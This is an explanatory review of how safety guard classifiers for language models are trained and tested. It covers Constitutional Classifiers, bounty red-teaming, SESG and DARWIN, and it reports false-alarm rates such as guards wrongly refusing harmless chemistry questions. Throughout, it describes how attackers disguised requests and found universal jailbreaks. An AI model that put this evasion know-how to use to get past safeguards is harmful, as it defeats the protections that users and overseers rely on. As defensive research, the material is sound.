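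*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested guards on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injections. Of the 113 prompts with three such words, IBM's Granite guard flagged twelve, Qwen3Guard flagged four, Llama Guard 4 flagged three, and Llama Guard 3 flagged one. When prompts had only one such word, Granite flagged two and the other three guards flagged none. ShieldGemma flagged no NotInject prompts, but it also missed 40% of the harmful OR-Bench prompts in the earlier test, so its lack of false positives may partly reflect a high threshold for flagging any prompt.

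### How hard negatives weaken a cue

The usual remedy is to add hard negatives. If a harmful prompt and its harmless counterpart contain the same alarming word, the word no longer predicts the label. OpenAI's templates about identity groups worked this way. Developers can also base new hard negatives on false alarms from a guard already in use.

Countering the refusal cue requires the reverse, harmful responses that contain a refusal. Suppose the invented example has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless responses, so 30 of the harmful ones contain the phrase. Adding it to 120 more raises its rate among harmful responses from 3% to 15%. The ratio falls from 20 to 4, and the shift falls from 3.0 to ln 4, about 1.4. Removing the shift completely would require adding the phrase to 570 of the original harmful responses instead of 120, so that 60% of each kind contain it. A guard may need far fewer,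 because it can also learn that a refusal combined with harmful content is harmful.

A guard model trained on pairs of harmful and harmless prompts learns to use whatever differs between the two prompts in a pair. *HaloGuard 1.0* tries to limit that difference to the user's purpose by having a model write both prompts in a single step, with much of the same vocabulary. The harmless prompt takes one of nine fixed angles, such as law or medicine.

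But a guard could learn to treat the scholarly angle itself as a sign that a prompt is safe. It would then pass harmful requests presented as research, much like the ones most guards missed in Young's test. HaloGuard's developers also add research pretexts to harmful prompts, which should weaken this cue. Their published benchmark scores are for the finished guard, so they don't show how much the pairs or the pretexts contributed.

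### When generated pairs add a new cue

Generated examples can introduce a superficial cue when only one class goes through a particular processing step. An early version of HaloGuard's data contained translations of harmful prompts but not of harmless ones. According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, the resulting classifier treated any non-Latin script as a sign of harm and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as harmful with near certainty. The developers then translated both harmful and harmless prompts.

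Some imbalance between languages remains in the finished data. About 45% of the English prompts are harmful, compared with 25% of those in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. By the same calculation as before, writing in one of those three languages instead of English shifts the log-odds by about 0.9 towards "safe". This effect is much weaker than that of the refusal cue, but the bias is now towards missing harmful prompts.

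A generator's style can have the same effect. If people wrote most of the harmful prompts in a training set and a model wrote most of the harmless ones, a guard could learn to recognise the model's prose. *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (2026) found this kind of problem in search, where generated negatives carried traces that a system could use as a shortcut. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) describes a sensible precaution for guard data, in which each of 74 generator models wrote both the risky and the harmless member of its pairs, so no model's style belongs to only one label.

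*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) suggests how much an example's source can matter, using classifiers simpler than guard models. Fomin combined 18 datasets of attacks and ordinary text, most of which were entirely malicious or entirely benign. The study trained probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, and measured AUC, the chance that a malicious item scores higher than a benign one. The AUC was 0.996 on new items from familiar datasets, but fell to 0.912 when each dataset in turn was held out of training and used for testing. Another classifier identified an item's source dataset 96.6% of the time.

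The probes could therefore have used the source as a shortcut, but Fomin doesn't claim this caused the fall in performance. Removing the 14 features he identified as shortcuts changed the AUC by only 0.1 points on a 100-point scale. Performance also fell on datasets that contained both labels, where the source alone doesn't determine the label.

Evidence that pairs help is just as indirect. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that training on harmful and harmless prompts with the same vocabulary made probes more robust, but only in a pilot study. For guard models, HaloGuard's translation failure was observed during development, and Tasawong and colleagues studied vocabulary in general. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how far a guard relies on a generator's style when only examples with one label have that style. A developer could test this by training two guards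 on the same harmful prompts, one with harmless counterparts written by people and the other with counterparts written by a model, and comparing their false alarms on real users' messages.

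## Attack tests of classifiers trained from written rules

An attacker who finds a cue that a guard relies on can exploit it, and can try again whenever the guard catches the attempt. A fixed test set can't reproduce this, so Anthropic paid people to attack its Constitutional Classifiers, a pair of guards trained mostly on generated text. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how the company built the guards and what the attackers extracted.

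The guards have a much narrower scope than Llama Guard or WildGuard. They screen for information that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that make a model answer nearly every forbidden question in a field. Sharma and colleagues argue that making such a weapon takes many steps, and that a non-expert would need detailed, reliable help with most of them.

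### From written rules to training data

The training data comes from six steps.

1. People write a constitution that lists restricted and permitted content. In the version for chemical weapons, the restricted half covers acquiring, producing and dispersing certain highly toxic chemicals. The permitted half covers subjects such as school chemistry, common medicines and cleaning products. It also includes unrelated crimes such as phishing, because this guard has only one subject.
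2. A "helpful-only" model, which has had no training to refuse, writes queries about every category. It then writes a harmful and a harmless answer to each query.
3. Another model removes accidental refusals.
4. Augmentation multiplies the examples through translation, paraphrase, different system prompts and known jailbreak styles, separately and in combination.
5. In automated red teaming, the helpful-only model reads descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and writes new attacks.
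6. The team adds pools of ordinary harmless queries and answers.

The instruction that produced a text largely determines its label, as it did in OpenAI's failed attempt with uncurated data. The third step removes refusals where the instruction asked for a harmful answer, which are a common source of wrong labels. Sharma and colleagues call this filtering crucial but give no error rate for the finished labels.

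Classifiers trained without the text generated from the permitted half of the constitution caught far fewer attacks, even though the pools of ordinary harmless text stayed in the training set. Sharma and colleagues put the benefit of the permitted half at over 40%. This is probably because the team compares classifiers at a fixed rate of false alarms. A classifier that confuses school chemistry with weapons work needs a higher threshold to stay within that rate, so it misses more attacks. The generated harmless text works like a large collection of hard negatives, an approach that *HaloGuard 1.0* extends to many more subjects.

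Automated red teaming improved the first set of classifiers, but the team did not use it for a later set because its supposedly harmless examples were too close to the restricted categories.

Classifiers built on a plain pretrained model did better than those built on a version with Anthropic's usual safety training. Sharma and colleagues suggest that safety training teaches a model a notion of harm that conflicts with the constitution.

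### A verdict at every token

The input classifier reads the user's whole prompt and classifies it once. The output classifier's task is harder because users see an answer while the model is still writing it. After every token, the classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate crosses a threshold.

During training, the classifier has only one label for the whole answer, although a harmful answer may begin with a harmless paragraph. The loss compares that label with the prediction at every token:

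L = λ × L(text) + Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ)

Here y is the label, pₜ is the predicted probability of harm after t tokens, and BCE is binary cross-entropy, which equals −ln pₜ for a harmful answer and −ln(1 − pₜ) for a harmless one. L(text) is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, used as a regulariser with weight λ.

The classifier produces a raw score sₜ between 0 and 1 at each token. The team mixes that score with the highest score so far:

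pₜ = (1 − ω) × sₜ + ω × max(s₁, …, sₜ)

Suppose the raw scores on a harmful answer are 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3. If ω is 0, the loss at the fourth token is −ln 0.3, or about 1.2, which penalises the classifier for a low score after it has flagged the harm. If ω is 1, the loss there is −ln 0.9, or about 0.1. Setting ω to 1 matches real use, since the system would have stopped the answer at the third token. But it can make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token gets corrected. The team therefore starts with ω at 0 and raises it to 1 over the first three quarters of training.

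A classifier can also recognise a harmful answer too late. In a test of 10,000 attack attempts, the system blocked 96.7%, but in 117 of these it had already produced harmful information before the answer was stopped. About 4.5% of attempts therefore got past the classifiers or were stopped too late.

### Where people still do the work

Language models write most of the training text, but people write the rules, and contractors supply the pool of harmless queries.

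Real conversations also determine how suspicious the classifiers can be. For the chemical-weapons system, the team tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and chose the pair that caught the most attacks within three limits on false alarms:

- at most 0.5 points more refusals on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats;
- at most 5% refusals on single messages from WildChat;
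- at most 5 points more refusals on OR-Bench's harmless prompts.

Without real messages, the team could have measured false alarms only on text similar to its training data. Finally, people attack the finished system.

### Over 3,000 hours of attacks on a prototype

For the first large test, Anthropic chose 405 people from 800 applicants. An estimated 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Participants tried to find one jailbreak that would get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report and paid $95,000 in total.

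Sharma and colleagues estimate the effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The usual description, "over 3,000 hours", comes from the lower end of that interval. They calibrated the estimate using participants' own reports, so it may be too high.

To grade an answer, one model made a checklist of details from an unrestricted model's answers, and another counted how many of them appeared in the attacker's answer. An answer passed if it got at least half the unrestricted model's score. None of the 113 reports had passing answers to all ten questions, although nine had more than six. When answers had to be fully detailed to pass, no report had more than five, and the most successful participant had six across all their reports.

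One report seemed to succeed, but the cause was a software fault that better training data wouldn't have prevented. The fault let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the classifier had flagged the answer.

The prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, far too much for a public product. The high refusal rate also makes the result hard to interpret, because a system that refused everything would never fail this test.

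Finding no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours is also weaker evidence of robustness than it may seem. If testers find such jailbreaks at a constant rate, finding none in H hours gives a 95% upper limit on that rate of about 3/H, by the same reasoning as for an audit that finds no errors. The rate could therefore be as high as one per 1,570 hours, and the 183 active participants could together work that long in less than nine hours each.

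A jailbreak had to get answers to all ten questions to count as universal, so one difficult question could disqualify an otherwise broad jailbreak. Only four reports contained an answer to the hardest question at half detail, compared with over 30 for the easiest. Simon Willison criticised this requirement on his weblog, arguing that a jailbreak that worked on some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps.

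Sharma and colleagues defend the goal with a simple model of a weapons project in which every step has to succeed. With an unguarded model, each step succeeds 95% of the time. With the classifiers, they assume a 60% chance of a detailed answer and a 40% chance of a partial one that leads to success half the time. The chance of completing a step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. Over 50 steps, the classifiers reduce the chance of completing the project by a factor of

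(0.95 / 0.77)⁵⁰ ≈ 36,000

Sharma and colleagues' own simulation gives a median reduction of about 100,000-fold. Both figures assume that nobody can retry a failed step. If a person could retry each failed step once, with the same odds, the chance of success per step would be 1 − 0.23² ≈ 0.947 with the classifiers and 1 − 0.05² ≈ 0.998 without them. The reduction over 50 steps would then be only about 13-fold. They acknowledge that real users could recover from some errors by asking again, and they present the model as an illustration.

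They also reran a tenth of the attackers' prompts with different parts of the defence in place. An unrestricted model gave harmful answers to about 16%, and a model with ordinary safety training to about 14%. Adding the input classifier lowered the rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers to 0.5%. The unrestricted model's rate was low because many participants changed the questions so much that even a full answer gave little of the forbidden information.

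### A version that people could use

The team then built a second system that covered only chemical weapons, with a much longer list of permitted subjects, more training data and more kinds of augmentation. They used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, for both classifiers. In automated tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked about 95% of jailbreak attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them.

For comparison, the team gave the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet written instructions for the same task. They tested it with instructions alone, with reasoning before the verdict, and with 32 labelled examples. The trained Haiku classifiers caught more attacks than all three versions. Generated training data therefore improved detection beyond what a stronger model achieved with instructions or a few examples.

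The classifiers raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled. Given sampling error, the true increase could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6 points. Anthropic's web page announcing the results, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), describes the increase as not statistically significant. With so few refusals, the lack of significance reflects the sample size and doesn't show that the classifiers have no effect on harmless users.

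False positives mainly affect people who ask about chemistry. In 1,000 real conversations about chemistry, Claude refused 3.6% by itself and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. Larger classifiers made fewer of these errors at the same level of protection, which suggests that the small model's limited knowledge of chemistry causes some of them.

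Running the classifiers required an estimated 23.7% more compute. The estimate is based on token prices and a sample of real traffic, in which the average input had about 19,300 tokens and the average answer about 600. Nearly all of the text the classifiers process is therefore user input.

### How the team kept test attacks out of training

A jailbreak test is too easy if the classifier has trained on the same ways of disguising harmful requests. To make the test attacks, Sharma and colleagues started with ten questions about chemical weapons and combined techniques from published research, internal red teaming and automatic rewriting. They kept only prompts that got a harmful answer from the helpful-only model. Otherwise, a prompt that failed because its disguise confused the model would count as a success for the classifiers.

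Some of these techniques also appeared in the training augmentations, so the team made a separate set of 5,681 attempts using only techniques and transformations missing from the augmentation pipeline. Some were entirely new, and others targeted systems with classifiers.

This is a stronger test than a random split of generated data, but it holds out only the disguises. All 5,681 attempts target the same ten questions, so they provide much less independent evidence than 5,681 unrelated attempts would. Anthropic's staff also designed both the training transformations and the test attacks. The team chose the thresholds to catch as many of its jailbreak attempts as possible, apparently using the collection that includes the held-out ones. This probably had little effect on the result, because there were only two thresholds to adjust.

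It is also unclear which attempts the main result covers. Sharma and colleagues say the 95% was measured on held-out attempts, while Anthropic's announcement reports a 4.4% attack success rate on 10,000 generated prompts.

Surprisingly, the output classifier did better on the held-out set than on familiar attacks. One reason is that the set was new only to the input classifier. A prompt disguised in an unfamiliar way can still produce an ordinary harmful answer, which the output classifier has learned to recognise. The unfamiliar attacks also tended to produce poorer answers, which Sharma and colleagues suspect looked more suspicious.

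### More data and more transformations

The team retrained the classifiers with different amounts of data while holding the false alarm rate constant. Classifiers trained on more data caught substantially more attacks. In a second experiment, which used a quarter of the full training text, adding more kinds of transformation generally helped. Larger classifier models also did better, and the performance of the larger input classifiers dropped less on the held-out attacks.

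OpenAI's classifier got worse when Markov and colleagues added uncurated synthetic data. Anthropic got the opposite result, possibly because it filtered out refusals, generated both restricted and permitted text, concentrated on one narrow subject, and had no large human-labelled set for the generated data to dilute. Without such a set, the experiment doesn't show how the generated examples would compare with attacks written by people.

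### Why the results of the two systems can't be combined

Sharma and colleagues tested one guard that survived 3,000 hours of attacks and a different guard that increased refusals by only 0.38 points, but no guard that achieved both results.

| | Prototype | Chemical-weapons system |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Model used for the classifiers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
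| Automated red teaming in training | Yes | No |
| Attacks in the main test | Written by people | Assembled automatically |
| Standard for a harmful answer | Half the unrestricted model's score | A quarter of its topics, plus further checks |
| Refusals on real traffic | About 44% in total | 0.38 points above the unguarded model |

For a third system, the team applied the improved methods to the prototype's broader subject, which lowered refusals on real traffic to about 1.74%. When the team replayed the participants' attacks against this system, fewer succeeded than against the prototype. But the participants had designed those attacks for the prototype and had no chance to adapt them to the new system.

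### A public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to make a Claude model guarded by Constitutional Classifiers answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants held over 300,000 chats and spent an estimated 3,700 hours. Anthropic reports that nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that was borderline universal because it needed changes for some questions. The successful participants mostly disguised the request, the answer or both.

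The demonstration does not show that this system was weaker than the prototype, because two equally strong systems could easily have produced these two results. If a universal jailbreak takes 3,700 hours to find on average, the chance of finding none in 4,720 hours is e^(−4,720/3,700), or about 28%.

The conditions favoured attackers in some ways. An automatic grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions in it. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout, whereas a company could respond to attacks on a live product by retraining them. But the test lasted only a week, and Anthropic announced its prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 two days after the start. It paid the four participants $55,000 in total.

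The grader made mistakes too. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of the submissions for one question. Anthropic estimates that a rerun would have changed 0.26% of all results.

### Reading the question and the answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the next version, which uses an exchange classifier that reads both the question and the answer and updates its verdict as the model generates the answer. The earlier output classifier read only the answer, so it could miss an answer whose meaning depended on the question. The new design required no new kind of training data, because the existing input classifier worked well in the new role.

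An exchange classifier takes a lot of compute to run, so Cunningham and colleagues first run a classifier that needs less. This first stage checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the exchange classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because it never refuses anything by itself.

In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe on the internal activations of the model it protects. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already produced those activations. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the decision is based on the two classifiers' combined scores.

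The probe has the same training problem as the earlier output classifier, a single label for a long text. Cunningham and colleagues average its scores over 16 tokens and then weight the loss at each position t by the averaged score zₜ:

wₜ = exp(zₜ / τ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ / τ)

τ is set to 1, so if a harmful exchange has averaged scores of −3, −3 and 4, the last position gets about 99.8% of the weight. The probe can then score the harmless opening low without being penalised. In a harmless exchange, the same formula puts most of the weight on any confident false alarm.

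The team compared four systems by how often attackers found a "high-risk vulnerability". An attack counted as one if it got the system to answer at least six of eight questions with half the detail of an unrestricted model. The table gives compute relative to the older design.

| System | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Rate per 1,000 queries | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
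| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The first row reports a test that was missing in 2025, in which people attacked the older design at a refusal rate that users could tolerate. They found four jailbreaks that got the model to answer all eight questions at half detail. By their own account, these took an average of 27 hours each. Refusing 44% of traffic may therefore explain much of the prototype's clean record, although the models and questions also differed.

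The saving in compute is clear, but the ranking by robustness is less certain because attackers found so few vulnerabilities. At the older design's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and the chance of seeing one or none would be about 12%. The three newer systems all read the question with the answer, and pooling their results gives better evidence. Attackers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries to these systems, less than half the older design's rate. Attackers of the last two systems also had sample questions with grading checklists and larger rewards for universal jailbreaks, which should have made success more likely.

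Cunningham and colleagues found no universal jailbreak in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system. They also found none in the paid programme for the two-stage system without the probe, but experts outside the programme found some with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty programme can therefore miss attacks that others can find.

Some successful attacks also made the model's answers worse. One reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another reduced it to 49%. This difference suggests that attackers could find other attacks that reduce accuracy less.

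Refusals fell less than the main comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's 0.05% with the 0.38 points from 2025, but those figures come from different constitutions and measurements. In their own comparison, the older design's refusal rate was 0.073%. The final system also refused slightly more than the other two newer ones. None of these rates separates false alarms from correct refusals.

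### What the probe shows about training data

Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on about a quarter of the available exchanges and found that more examples didn't help. A linear probe has far fewer adjustable parameters than a language model, so it may have learned all it could. Anthropic's earlier finding that more generated data helps therefore depends on the kind of classifier.

They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work had never been used to train classifiers. This kept those red-teamers' habits out of the training data, which the earlier separation by transformation couldn't do for human attackers. The wording also implies that other red-teamers' exchanges were used for training, so at least some of the later classifiers probably learned from human attacks as well as generated text.

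Combining the probe with a small external classifier stopped more attacks than using either alone or combining two external classifiers. The probe and the external classifier were trained on much the same data, but their scores were less correlated than those of the two external classifiers. Using much the same examples to train a different kind of classifier therefore improved protection without new data. The team chose the score weights that worked best on the test set, which slightly favours the combination, but equal weights worked nearly as well.

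### Who else has tested the classifiers

Anthropic organised and graded all the tests with published figures. Cunningham and colleagues thank the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and the research organisation FAR.AI for attacking versions of the system, but they don't report what these groups found. They also don't identify the outside experts who found universal jailbreaks in the two-stage system.

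In May 2025, after the demonstration, Anthropic moved its invited attackers to the classifiers on Claude Opus 4, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* now invites reports of universal jailbreaks against its deployed systems. Such programmes give attackers a reason to report what they find, but outsiders can't calculate a success rate unless the company also publishes how many people tried and for how long.

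### Training data from 74 generators

Anthropic's published tests don't show whether using more models to write the training text would make a guard harder to defeat. Zhang and colleagues found that hate-speech detectors improved when the number of generators rose from one to eight. *SingGuard-NSFA* uses 74 generators for a guard that protects AI agents, which can use tools and act on a user's behalf. The guard looks for threats such as hidden instructions, theft of passwords and destructive commands.

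The developers at Ant Group gave each generator definitions of 185 kinds of risk, from which it wrote pairs of risky and harmless examples. In a second round, they also gave the generators an earlier risky example to build on. One model labelled every example, a stronger model checked the labels, and the pipeline discarded any example whose labels disagreed. The developers then used translation to extend the data to 133 languages.

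An ablation compares the two rounds. The table gives F1 in per cent for the smallest and largest guards on the developers' own test of user messages and on attacks adapted from five public datasets.

| Training data | Training messages | 0.8B, own test | 0.8B, public attacks | 9B, own test | 9B, public attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions only | 484,862 | 94.6 | 87.7 | 96.7 | 90.2 |
| Definitions and an earlier example | 451,156 | 93.2 | 87.6 | 96.6 | 91.4 |
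| Both | 935,405 | 94.9 | 88.6 | 97.0 | 91.3 |

Every row uses the same 74 generators, so the experiment can't show whether 74 are better than one or eight. Nearly doubling the training set with more data of this kind raised the guards' F1 by at most 1.7 points in this table and slightly lowered it in one case.

In the public attack test, the largest guard caught nearly 98% of the attacks but wrongly flagged about 33% of the 1,120 harmless messages, compared with about 4% in its developers' own test. These false-alarm rates are calculated from the published precision and recall. The harmless messages in the public test came from collections built around attacks, so they may be harder to classify than everyday requests. The labels are also uncertain, because seven models voted on them and two of the seven had also labelled or checked the training data. SingGuard-NSFA still had a higher F1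 than all ten competing guards. The strongest competitor, AgentDoG1.5-FG, caught almost every attack but flagged about 73% of the harmless messages.

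## Evidence from guard models updated in use

A guard with a fixed training set can lose coverage even if nobody invents a new attack. Suppose a guard blocks 95 of 100 known jailbreaks, and attackers use all 100 equally often. If four in five of the blocked attackers switch to one of the five jailbreaks that work, the guard will stop only 19% of attempts. New disguises and new kinds of harmful request lower its coverage further.

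Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, measured a slower decline. They collected about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless messages dated February to December 2023, and trained a detector on the first month. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

Attackers in this test couldn't react to the detector, which may be why its performance declined so slowly. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from 76 templates on a public website. The researchers simulated each day's attacks by drawing templates according to users' votes and adding a different harmful request to each. The votes reflect which templates worked on 2023 chatbots, not which ones got past this detector.

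### The update loop

To keep a guard current, a developer can repeat six steps.

1. Detect a pattern that the guard gets wrong, from user traffic, customer reports or published attacks.
2. Confirm that the pattern is a real threat and describe where its limits lie.
3. Generate variants of the harmful examples, along with hard negatives.
4. Retrain the guard.
5. Test it on the new pattern and on everything it could do before, which is called a regression check.
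6. Deploy the new version and keep watching.

OpenAI's active learning was an early loop of this kind, though it relied mainly on people labelling real messages. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested training a guard model on generated jailbreaks, starting with one successful example of each of six kinds. They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model make 1,000 attempts per kind to write variants with other harmful requests, then fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 on the results and harmless chats. This cut the attack success rate, averaged over three protected chat models, by 99.6% for new attacks of the same kinds and by 93.6% for modified versions.

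Much of the improvement came from the variants. With one observed example of each kind of attack, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time without variants and about 1.3% with the full number. When the team used fewer variants, they repeated examples to keep the training set the same size. The improvement therefore came from variety rather than the amount of training. Most ablations on guard datasets can't be used to separate these two effects.

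Fine-tuning the guard barely raised refusals on harmless messages from WildChat. But its training data also included harmless WildChat messages, so the test messages were similar to those it had trained on.

Peng and colleagues assume that someone can recognise a successful jailbreak after the user has received the answer. Their approach therefore suits misuse that takes many exchanges, and they warn against relying on it alone where a single answer could do serious damage.

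### Sangfor's guard in production

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) gives the most detailed account of a full update loop in production. It describes SESG, the system that Sangfor Technologies, a company in Shenzhen, uses to update its 1.7-billion-parameter guard. SESG looks for cases where the guard fails on familiar harms disguised in new ways or on new harmful subjects expressed in ordinary language.

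For a new disguise, the company's security staff collect at least 30 examples from customer feedback, internal attack exercises, research papers and forums, and write a description of the technique. For new subjects, they rely on customer reports and on software that looks for unusual conversations. The software converts each conversation x into an embedding φ(x), a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then averages the distance to the ten nearest training examples x′:

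s(x) = (1/10) Σ (1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′)))

The software keeps conversations that score above the 99th percentile of the training set's scores and groups similar ones. Staff review only groups of at least 30 and decide whether each is a new harm, a harmless change in use or noise. About 1% of traffic that resembles the training data would also pass the threshold, so the grouping and staff review are important for filtering it out.

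Once the staff confirm a threat, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.1 write about 4,000 examples, half harmful and half harmless. Using several models makes the text more varied and gets around a single model's refusals. If the threat is a new disguise, the models rewrite harmful and harmless messages that people have already labelled, and 20% to 30% of the harmless examples are hard negatives. If it is a new subject, all the harmless examples are hard negatives. Those for gambling included a question about how banks can detect illegal flows of money. A model then checks each label against criteria derived from the staff's evidence.

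SESG next selects training examples according to the current guard's mistakes. The guard judges each example eight times, and the example counts as hard if the guard is ever wrong or its average confidence is 0.8 or less. SESG keeps every hard example. It also adds easy examples, a quarter as many as the hard ones for the label that the guard handles worse and half as many for the other label. If 1,500 harmful and 500 harmless examples were hard, it would add 375 easy harmful examples and 250 easy harmless ones, for totals of 1,875 and 750. The resulting training set is usually unbalanced, even though the batch it is drawn from is balanced.

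Training without the easy examples lowered F1 on gambling from 98.6 to 90.1. Ming and colleagues report a fall from 98.4 to 89.4 on role-play jailbreaks, but the detection and false positive rates in the same table imply an F1 of about 93.6. Training on all 4,000 examples worked about as well as training on the selection, so the main benefit of selection is a smaller training set.

### Regression checks

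Each round trains a fresh copy of the base model on all the data kept so far, so a bad round leaves no trace in the next one. SESG then decides what to do from the F1 scores:

- If F1 on the new threat is below 90, it generates new data.
- If F1 is at least 95 and no earlier threat has lost more than five points, it deploys the guard.
- Otherwise, it applies a second stage of training, by reinforcement learning, and tests again.

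After two failures, people take over.

The five-point limit applies only to the difference from the previous version, so small losses could add up. A model could lose four points in each of five rounds, pass every check, and end up 20 points lower. This didn't happen in the published rounds. F1 on the first threat, harmful requests rewritten in classical Chinese, was 96.7 after the round that addressed it and 96.2 five rounds later.

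The rule also covers only earlier threats, not general ability, which Ming and colleagues tracked separately on six public benchmarks. Between the original guard and the sixth update, five scores rose and one fell by 0.2 points. But the fourth update lowered F1 on OpenAI's moderation set from 77.8 to 73.8, and the fifth restored most of the loss.

### Live results and offline tests

In production from April to June 2026, 15 threats required new training, and SESG handled 14 of them. The exception was an attack in a low-resource language that the generating models wrote poorly. Before SESG, the staff could handle three or four threats a month.

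An update took about 16 hours, or 24 with the second training stage, and about two of those hours were human work. The manual process took 40 to 90 hours. Ming and colleagues say the update took roughly a fifth of the time, but their figures imply anywhere from 18% to 60%.

All the published detection and false positive rates come from offline tests. The paper gives both rates for two threats.

| Threat | Guard | Harmful caught | Harmless flagged |
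|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | Original | 42.6% | 17.8% |
| Gambling | Updated | 98.9% | 1.5% |
| Role-play jailbreaks | Original | 97.4% | 66.9% |
| Role-play jailbreaks | Updated | 97.7% | 1.7% |

The original guard missed most harmful messages about gambling. On role-play it made the opposite error, flagging about 430 of 643 harmless messages. The updated guard flagged about 11.

These figures don't measure rates in live traffic. The paper says the test sets consist of harmful messages the guard let through and harmless ones it wrongly flagged, plus some harmless messages that staff wrote. Testing a guard on its own errors makes it look worse than it is, which exaggerates the improvement. The paper's description of the test sets must also be incomplete, because the original guard caught 97.4% of the harmful role-play messages.

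Tests based on published attacks avoid this problem. Ming and colleagues reproduced two attack methods and took existing prompts from a third. Each method uses one of the disguises that SESG had trained on. The test sets contain only harmful prompts, so recall can be calculated from the F1 scores. It rose from 60% to 89%, from 70% to 94% and from 56% to 86% on the three sets. The guard had therefore learned to detect attacks beyond the particular messages in Sangfor's traffic.

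The guard model improved much less on requests disguised in ways it hadn't been trained on. The sixth threat hides requests in mathematical notation. Five updates on other threats raised the model's F1 on this threat only from 58.0 to 68.7. The sixth update, which included examples of the threat, raised it to 97.0.

The comparison with other guards is less informative because some of the threats depend on local rules. One harmful example asks about hot pot in Chongqing and falsely assumes that the city belongs to South Korea. Qwen3Guard 8B had an F1 of 21 on claims of this kind, but allowing them is correct for a guard whose policy doesn't forbid them.

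Sangfor has released the nine test sets, so outsiders can run their own guards on them. The paper does not mention releasing Sangfor's guard or its training data. It also does not report a live false positive rate, how long each threat circulated before staff confirmed it, or scores for the other eight threats that SESG dealt with.

### Generating attacks during training

Sangfor's loop starts after a guard has failed in use. In *DARWIN* (July 2026), Qi, Wu and colleagues try to find failures before they occur in use. Their attack program disguises both harmful and harmless prompts, using a pool of disguises that grows from 50 to 200 during training. For each training prompt, it tries disguises until the current guard gives the wrong verdict or the attempts run out, and the guard then trains on the result.

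The training loss has two terms:

L = average of [CE(guard(x̃), y) + λ × CE(guard(x), y)]

Here x is the original prompt, x̃ is its disguised version, y is the label they share, and CE is the cross-entropy penalty. The first term trains the guard to recognise the disguised prompt, and the second keeps it from forgetting the original. Suppose a prompt is harmful, and the guard puts the probability of harm at 95% for the original but 20% for the disguised version. With λ at 1, the value the team used, the penalty is 0.05 for the original and 1.61 for the disguised version, so training concentrates on the latter. If that training then lowered the original's probability to 50%, its penalty would rise to 0.69 and training would push the probability back up.

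Because the disguised prompt x̃ keeps the original label, that label is wrong if the disguise removes the harmful request. Searching for the guard's mistakes makes wrong labels more common among the prompts it finds. Suppose 50 of 1,000 disguised prompts are no longer harmful and the guard correctly passes them all, while it misses 10% of the other 950. The search would count 145 successes, of which 50, about a third, would be mislabelled. When Qi and colleagues measure attacks on guards, they use GPT-4o to confirm that each disguised prompt keeps its original purpose. This check is at least as important for the training data.

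The finished guard, DARWIN-Guard, caught an average of 95.0% of harmful prompts on nine public benchmarks, none of which used prompts written by its attack program. YuFeng-XGuard, the best of the other guards, averaged 89.0%. On JailbreakHub, a collection of jailbreaks from online communities, DARWIN-Guard caught 95.2% and YuFeng-XGuard caught 80.8%.

A harder test used families of attack that the team had kept out of training. These attacks succeeded against the guard 54% of the time when the pool had 50 disguises and 26% of the time once it had grown to 200. Training with the pool fixed at 50 lowered the rate only to 49%, so learning from more disguises helped the guard against unfamiliar ones.

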